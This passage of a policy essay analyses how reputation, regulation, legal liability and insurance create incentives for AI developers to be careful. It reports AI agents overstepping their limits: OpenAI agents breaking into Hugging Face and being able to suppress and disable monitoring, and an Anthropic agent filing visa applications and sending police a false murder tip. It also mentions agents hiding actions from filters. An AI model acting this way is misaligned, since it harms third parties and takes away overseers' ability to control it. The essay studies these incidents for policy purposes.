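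Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay every regulator unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught. In the same example, with a standard payment of $10 million, a thorough regulator keeps $9 million after the extra cost. A superficial regulator earns only $7 million on average if the government discovers 30% of missed violations. Being thorough is more profitable as long as the government would discover more than 10% of what a superficial regulator misses. The government therefore doesn't have to inspect everything, but it needs some independent way to discover missed violations, such as repeating a few audits.

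### Would certificates let the market reward careful developers?

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that independent certification would turn safety from a cost into a competitive advantage. They point out that developers who publish their products' weaknesses now help competitors and opposing lawyers, while those who say little avoid this. Buyers can't verify what developers say, so openness earns little trust. A certificate could show that a developer had dealt with its product's weaknesses without requiring it to publish them all.

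When researchers surveyed 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% thought that companies that handle AI more responsibly have a better chance of doing well financially. Only 14%, or about eight people, rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. This suggests that some investors would use better information. But the survey is small, and investors who agree that responsible companies do well may not pay more for their shares.

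The financial reward for being careful depends on how strict the certifier is. Suppose 30% of developers are careful, and buyers would pay $100 more for a product they knew came from a careful developer. A strict certifier passes 95% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones. About 67% of certified developers are then careful, compared with 3% of uncertified ones, so a certificate raises the price by about $64. Being careful increases a developer's chance of certification by 75 percentage points, which earns it about $48 more per sale on average.

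If the certifier passes 60% of careless developers instead, the certificate raises the price by only about $35. Being careful increases a developer's chance of certification by 35 percentage points, so it earns the developer about $12 more per sale on average. A lenient certifier can therefore remove three-quarters of the reward for being careful, even though it still passes careful developers more often than careless ones.

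Papakonstantinou and colleagues also want certificates to cover both a system's real-world benefits and the harms it avoids. A hospital would learn more from such a certificate than from test scores. But the benefits depend on the hospital's patients and staff as well as the model, so somebody would have to study each kind of use separately.

If certificates work, they will probably change what developers' reputations are based on rather than make reputation unnecessary. Few customers will read an audit report, but many may hear that a developer failed an audit. Customers also have to rely on the developer's reputation for anything the auditor didn't examine. That reputation is a better guide if the developer expects further audits, because the developer then has more reason to fear that someone will discover careless work.

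Audits will do less to protect people whose safety doesn't matter to the buyer. METR published its findings about the Hugging Face attack on 26 August 2026, and ChatGPT still had record use in September.

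## Does legal liability reach what reputation misses?

People harmed by an AI model they never bought can't take their business elsewhere, but they can sue the developer. The prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on what its customers know or want.

In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, $1 billion of safety work lowered the risk by one percentage point, but it was worth only $250 million to a developer concerned about its reputation. If the developer also had to pay for the harm, the disaster would cost it all $500 billion it had, and the same work would be worth $5 billion. That is half of the $10 billion society gains, but enough to make the work profitable. Reputation adds nothing to the $5 billion, because liability alone would already bankrupt the developer.

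### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible if the animal hurts anyone.

Suppose the risk of the disaster is 3% without the safety work and 2% with it, and a court would consider the work reasonable. Under strict liability, the work reduces the developer's expected payments from $15 billion to $10 billion. Under negligence, a developer that does the work pays nothing even if the disaster happens, so the work reduces its expected payments from $15 billion to zero.

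Negligence therefore gives the stronger incentive if courts can tell who was careful. But if victims had only a one in twenty chance of proving that the developer had skipped the safety work, doing that work would be worth $750 million to the developer, less than it costs. Proof could often be that hard to get, because most of the evidence is in the developer's own records and there is no agreed standard for how safe a model must be. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. Strict liability also rewards precautions that judges wouldn't think to require, such as new research into why a model misbehaves.

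Under a negligence rule, a careful developer can also ignore the risk that remains. A 2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster costs society $20 billion on average. If launching the model would earn the developer $6 billion and benefit nobody else, the model should not be launched. Under negligence, the developer would do the safety work, launch the model and keep $5 billion. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $10 billion in damages and cancel the launch.

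### When the developer can't pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that companies as well as individuals can be judgment-proof, even with insurance.

The problem is worse for smaller developers. In the example, strict liability makes the safety work profitable only for a developer with more than $100 billion, since 1% of anything less is under $1 billion. With perfectly informed courts, negligence would make it profitable for any developer with more than about $33 billion. This ranking depends on the model. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that negligence produces more care when care takes effort, but strict liability produces more when care costs money.

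A developer can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose, by putting its most dangerous work in a separate company with few assets.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules. The last column applies them to AI.

| Consideration | Favours liability | Favours regulation | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
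| Knowledge of the risk | Firms know more | Regulators know more | Developers know far more about their own models |
| Ability to pay | Firms can cover the harm | The harm exceeds their assets | Large developers can pay for ordinary errors but not for a catastrophe |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can identify who harmed them | Victims are scattered or can't trace the harm | A user can name the chatbot, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model helped |
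| Cost of running the system | Accidents are rare, so few cases reach court | Checking firms is cheap | There are few leading developers to supervise, but checking them requires scarce experts |

Lawsuits do fairly well on all four when a chatbot gives a paying customer bad advice. They do badly when criminals steal a model and use it to attack a power grid, but a regulator that knows less than the developer would also struggle to write the right rules.

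Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation because they fail for different reasons. Regulation is limited by regulators' imperfect information, while liability is weakened because firms may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages. A rule could require all developers, including those with little to lose in court, to restrict access to their model weights. The threat of damages would give wealthier developers a reason to address dangers that only they know about.

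### The dispute over product liability

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that lawsuits by customers add little safety to many widely sold products, because manufacturers already fear losing sales and breaking regulations. For example, the painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules, and Odwalla's juice sales fell 90% in 1996 after an E. coli outbreak. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, since the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar victims receive.

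Polinsky and Shavell also cite studies of three industries:

- American makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell no faster than before.
- Lawsuits against makers of a childhood vaccine rose from about two a year to 217 a year, and the vaccine stayed the same.
- In five case studies of vehicle defects, John Graham found that lawsuits had not been necessary for any of the safety improvements.

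Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this evidence is thin and that the products are unusual. Aircraft manufacturers would do much of the work that prevents crashes anyway, because aircraft need it to fly, and vaccine makers have few alternative designs. They also read Graham's case studies differently. Graham concluded that lawsuits had contributed to most of the improvements and had sometimes brought them about sooner. Goldberg and Zipursky also cite 1983 interviews in which executives of large firms indicated that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although it often left them unsure what to change.

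Customers may learn of a danger only after it has hurt many people. Goldberg and Zipursky note that defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell argue that the costs of product liability probably exceed its benefits for many widely sold products.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument depends on buyers learning about the harm. They accept that sales may hardly fall if injuries are infrequent, hard to trace to the product or slow to appear, or if the firm conceals them. They give the example of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. Customers who don't understand its benefits won't pay for it, but fear of a lawsuit might persuade the manufacturer to add it. They also warn that a court may overlook the shield for the same reason customers did.

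The argument is therefore much stronger for everyday chatbot errors than for rare dangerous behaviour or poor protection of model weights. It also relies on regulators. The part of the US Food and Drug Administration that evaluates medicines had about 3,000 employees when Polinsky and Shavell wrote, but American AI laws mostly require developers to disclose information.

Polinsky and Shavell don't extend their scepticism of product liability to harm suffered by strangers, such as fishermen who lose their income to an oil spill. Even prominent sceptics therefore don't expect reputation to protect people outside the market.

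Goldberg and Zipursky also think that people wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its manufacturer accountable, whether or not this makes products safer. A boycott doesn't give them that ability, because the money customers withhold doesn't go to the injured.

### How lawsuits can strengthen reputation

Ganuza, Gomez and Robles (2016) point out in *Product Liability versus Reputation* that market punishment is costly, although people often see reputation as a cheaper alternative to lawsuits. For example, customers who boycott a firm give up a product they found useful, and a quality premium raises the product's price. Ganuza and colleagues show that the law can reduce these costs, so liability and reputation can support as well as replace each other.

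Under the earlier formula, a firm that could save $10 million a year by cutting corners, with a 5% chance of discovery, needed a premium of about $22 million to stay careful. If the firm also had to pay an average of $6 million a year in damages for cutting corners, its gain would fall to $4 million and the required premium to about $9 million. If court cases also raised the chance of discovery to 10%, the required premium would fall to about $4.4 million.

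Lawsuits can make hidden problems more likely to come to light because judges can order firms to hand over internal documents. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that lawsuits sometimes uncover what newspapers then report and regulators act on. For example, the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman led more than 50 organisations to ask California to reconsider its agreement to OpenAI's restructuring. The coalition had already campaigned on the issue, so it isn't a neutral judge of the evidence, but the public could examine that evidence only because the case went to trial.

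Customers can learn from a negligence verdict whether the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the court may establish only that the product caused harm, so the verdict is less useful for telling a careless developer from an unlucky one. Strict liability could therefore make developers pay for harm more reliably while giving customers less information about them.

Secret settlements can keep customers from learning what a trial would reveal. For example, a family might be set to win $5 million in court, but the trial would expose internal emails and cost the developer $200 million in lost sales. The developer would gain by offering the family $20 million to settle confidentially. The family would be much better off, but other customers would learn nothing. The lawsuit would still have some deterrent effect, but it would cost the developer $20 million instead of $205 million.

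A developer with a more valuable reputation will pay more to settle lawsuits confidentially, so the firms that customers trust most may also be best able to keep evidence out of court. Firestone settled some early lawsuits over its tyres on confidential terms, which helped keep the danger from the public. Judges and lawmakers could limit such secrecy when a danger continues, although some families want privacy and might get less money without a confidentiality agreement.

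### Lawsuits over chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The companies had argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words, but the judge wasn't prepared to accept this at that stage. She also allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product.

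The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month, though it denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Character.AI later stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Bad publicity and political pressure may have contributed to both changes, so it's hard to isolate the effect of the lawsuits.

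Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops slowly and often in private, so it is hard for other customers to notice. That may be why reputation did not protect those who died, even though they had used the products themselves.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms they did not publish. The settlements may have spared the families a painful trial, but they meant that no jury would examine how Character.AI had designed and tested its chatbots. Kahn reported in October that the company had filed for bankruptcy. The filing doesn't show that lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, but anyone with a new claim may now recover little.

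State governments have sued too. Florida filed a case against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its Attorney General alleges that the company put speed and profit ahead of safety, ignored experts' warnings and sold a product that encourages self-harm and violence. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the ten counts include negligence and strict liability, and the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state also sued Sam Altman personally. Personal liability could give managers a reason to take care even where shareholders would pay most of the damages.

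### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

California's lawsuit is a better test of whether the law reaches harm that customers ignore. ChatGPT's use grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but Attorney General Rob Bonta sued over the break-in on 16 November 2026. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a "public nuisance" by endangering the public and critical infrastructure, and of deceiving people about its safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

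Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Taking the profits could be useful when nobody can measure the harm. If a developer saved $50 million by skipping safety work, taking away the $50 million would remove the gain, however much harm the incident caused. But to deter developers that expect to avoid detection, the penalty would have to exceed the gain.

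Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI replied that the case singles it out over a problem that faces "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Customers may find this persuasive, since switching to a competitor with the same problem wouldn't help, but a court need not accept it. In a well-known American case from 1932, judges held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them either. The law can therefore demand more care than any firm in an industry takes, which customers can't do by choosing among existing firms.

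The deception claim depends partly on what OpenAI promised. A developer that advertises its safety may face a stronger claim than one that promises nothing. This makes safety slogans riskier, but it could also lead companies to say less about safety.

Being candid carries a similar risk. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If plaintiffs use such reports as evidence, other developers may publish fewer. The Straits Times also quotes Bonta as referring to "80 known incidents". OpenAI had described 19 on its public page by mid-October, though the two counts may cover different kinds of events. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to withhold reports by punishing concealment more heavily than the original failure.

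### Making developers strictly liable

The European Union is about to make it easier for consumers to win such cases. Its revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, that it caused the harm, or both, as long as what it presumes is likely.

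The directive still doesn't cover many third parties harmed by AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of personal data. A company such as Hugging Face couldn't use the directive after a break-in. If a cyberattack shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital wouldn't. Organisations have to rely on contracts and other national liability laws.

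Support for broader strict liability has grown in the United States as more incidents have become public. Kahn describes two involving an Anthropic research agent, which tried to fill in visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Neither caused much harm, but Anthropic didn't tell the affected authorities until months later. The White House then ordered leading developers to disclose any known incidents immediately and help the organisations affected.

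Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push developers into their customers' businesses. It could fail where a developer can't pay or victims can't trace the harm. It would be especially hard on open-source developers, who publish a model's weights for anyone to use. They can't monitor users or withdraw the model once people have copied it, and they often give it away, so they have no revenue from it to cover future damages. An exemption would protect them, but it would leave their victims uncompensated and give developers a reason to publish a dangerous model instead of selling access to it.

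If a developer had to pay for every mistake a law firm made with its model, it might prefer to sell legal advice itself, because it could then supervise the work. Lawmakers could instead divide responsibility between the developer and the business using its model, though the best division isn't obvious. Manna, De Chiara and colleagues study a similar problem, in which an online platform can check the sellers who use it. They find that making the platform liable can either increase or reduce investment in safety, although it generally benefits society.

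### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability alone can't make a developer pay more than it has. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk while the developer could still pay them.

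In the $1 trillion example, victims could never collect $500 billion of the harm. If developers cause 100 near misses for every disaster, adding $5 billion in punitive damages for each near miss would cover the missing amount. Safety work that reduced both risks in proportion and made a disaster one percentage point less likely would also prevent one near miss on average. It would save the developer $5 billion in punitive damages on top of the $5 billion it already saved under strict liability, so the developer would gain the same $10 billion as society.

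The calculation depends on the number of near misses per disaster, which nobody knows. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, the right addition would be $500 million. A jury looking at one incident would have little basis for choosing between those ratios, and experts could reasonably disagree by far more than a factor of ten. A rough estimate might still be better than the implicit estimate of zero in ordinary damages, but a large error could bankrupt a careful developer.

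American law is also an obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and in 2007 that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. An award of $5 billion for an incident that caused $10 million in damage would be 500 times the ordinary damages. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation, and perhaps a change in how courts interpret the Constitution.

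Some precautions also prevent small accidents without making disasters less likely. A filter that stops clumsy agents might not stop one that can hide its actions. A developer could then avoid punitive damages while the larger danger remained. Weil would have courts award more when preventing the small harm would also have helped prevent the catastrophe, but that would be difficult for courts to judge too.

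Large penalties would also make admitting a near miss more expensive. OpenAI found most of its known agent incidents through its own searches, and a developer facing a $5 billion penalty might not search. The proposal would therefore work best alongside compulsory incident reporting or outside monitoring. It would also do nothing about a catastrophe that came without a near miss.

### Can insurers check developers?

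Insurance could make more money available to victims and give insurers a financial reason to check developers. But it could make developers less careful, because somebody else would pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Shavell (2005) concluded in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to weaken the firm's incentive to take care when they can't.

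For the $1 trillion example, the table shows what the $1 billion of safety work is worth to the developer under strict liability. The figures exclude reputation and assume the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

| Insurance | Insurer can see whether the developer is careful | Insurer can't see |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Covers the second $500 billion of harm | $10 billion | $5 billion |
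| Covers the full $1 trillion | $10 billion | Nothing |

An insurer lowers the premium for developers that do safety work if it can see that work. Otherwise it charges everyone the same, so a fully insured developer gains nothing by being careful. To see the work, the insurer has to examine the developer's systems and records much as an auditor would.

A developer wouldn't choose to pay a fair price to insure the second $500 billion, because it could never lose that money itself. This is the main economic argument for compulsory insurance. But Shavell warned that requiring insurance may keep firms with few assets out of an activity even when their participation would benefit society. A small AI company with a safe product might be unable to afford a policy priced for the industry's worst risks.

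*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm overall. Insurers can monitor customers, charge riskier ones more, refuse to cover them, or make them pay part of each loss. Some have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. But others have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information that could be used against them in court.

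Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. It would have less potential to improve safety where losses are small or fall on customers, because market forces already reinforce liability there. If this is right, insurers would be most useful where reputation is weakest. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though, and so has an interest in the conclusion.

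Trout wants lawmakers to require major developers to buy insurance against catastrophes from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A single insurer wouldn't have to lower its standards to compete. The members of a mutual would also share the cost of a disaster at any one of them, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because the risk would stay within the same company.

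American nuclear power offers a precedent for required liability insurance. Each plant site must have $500 million of private insurance from a pool of insurers that sends engineers to inspect plants. If an accident costs more, the industry's operators together contribute up to about $16 billion. This makes compensation more certain, but the law limits the operators' liability beyond that amount, so they would not have to pay the full cost of the worst possible accident. Insurers have decades of experience with reactors, but a catastrophic AI accident has never happened, so an AI insurer would have to rely on safety tests and expert judgment to set its prices.

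In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Exclusions leave businesses exposed to losses they may have assumed were covered, which could prompt them to question developers more closely.

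Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures against models that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 the insurer Armilla began offering cover at Lloyd's of London for losses from faulty chatbots. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard. These policies mainly suit businesses worried about ordinary errors, which have happened often enough for insurers to estimate a price.

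Leading AI developers have had insurance for only a small part of the harm they might cause. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person it spoke to put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster.
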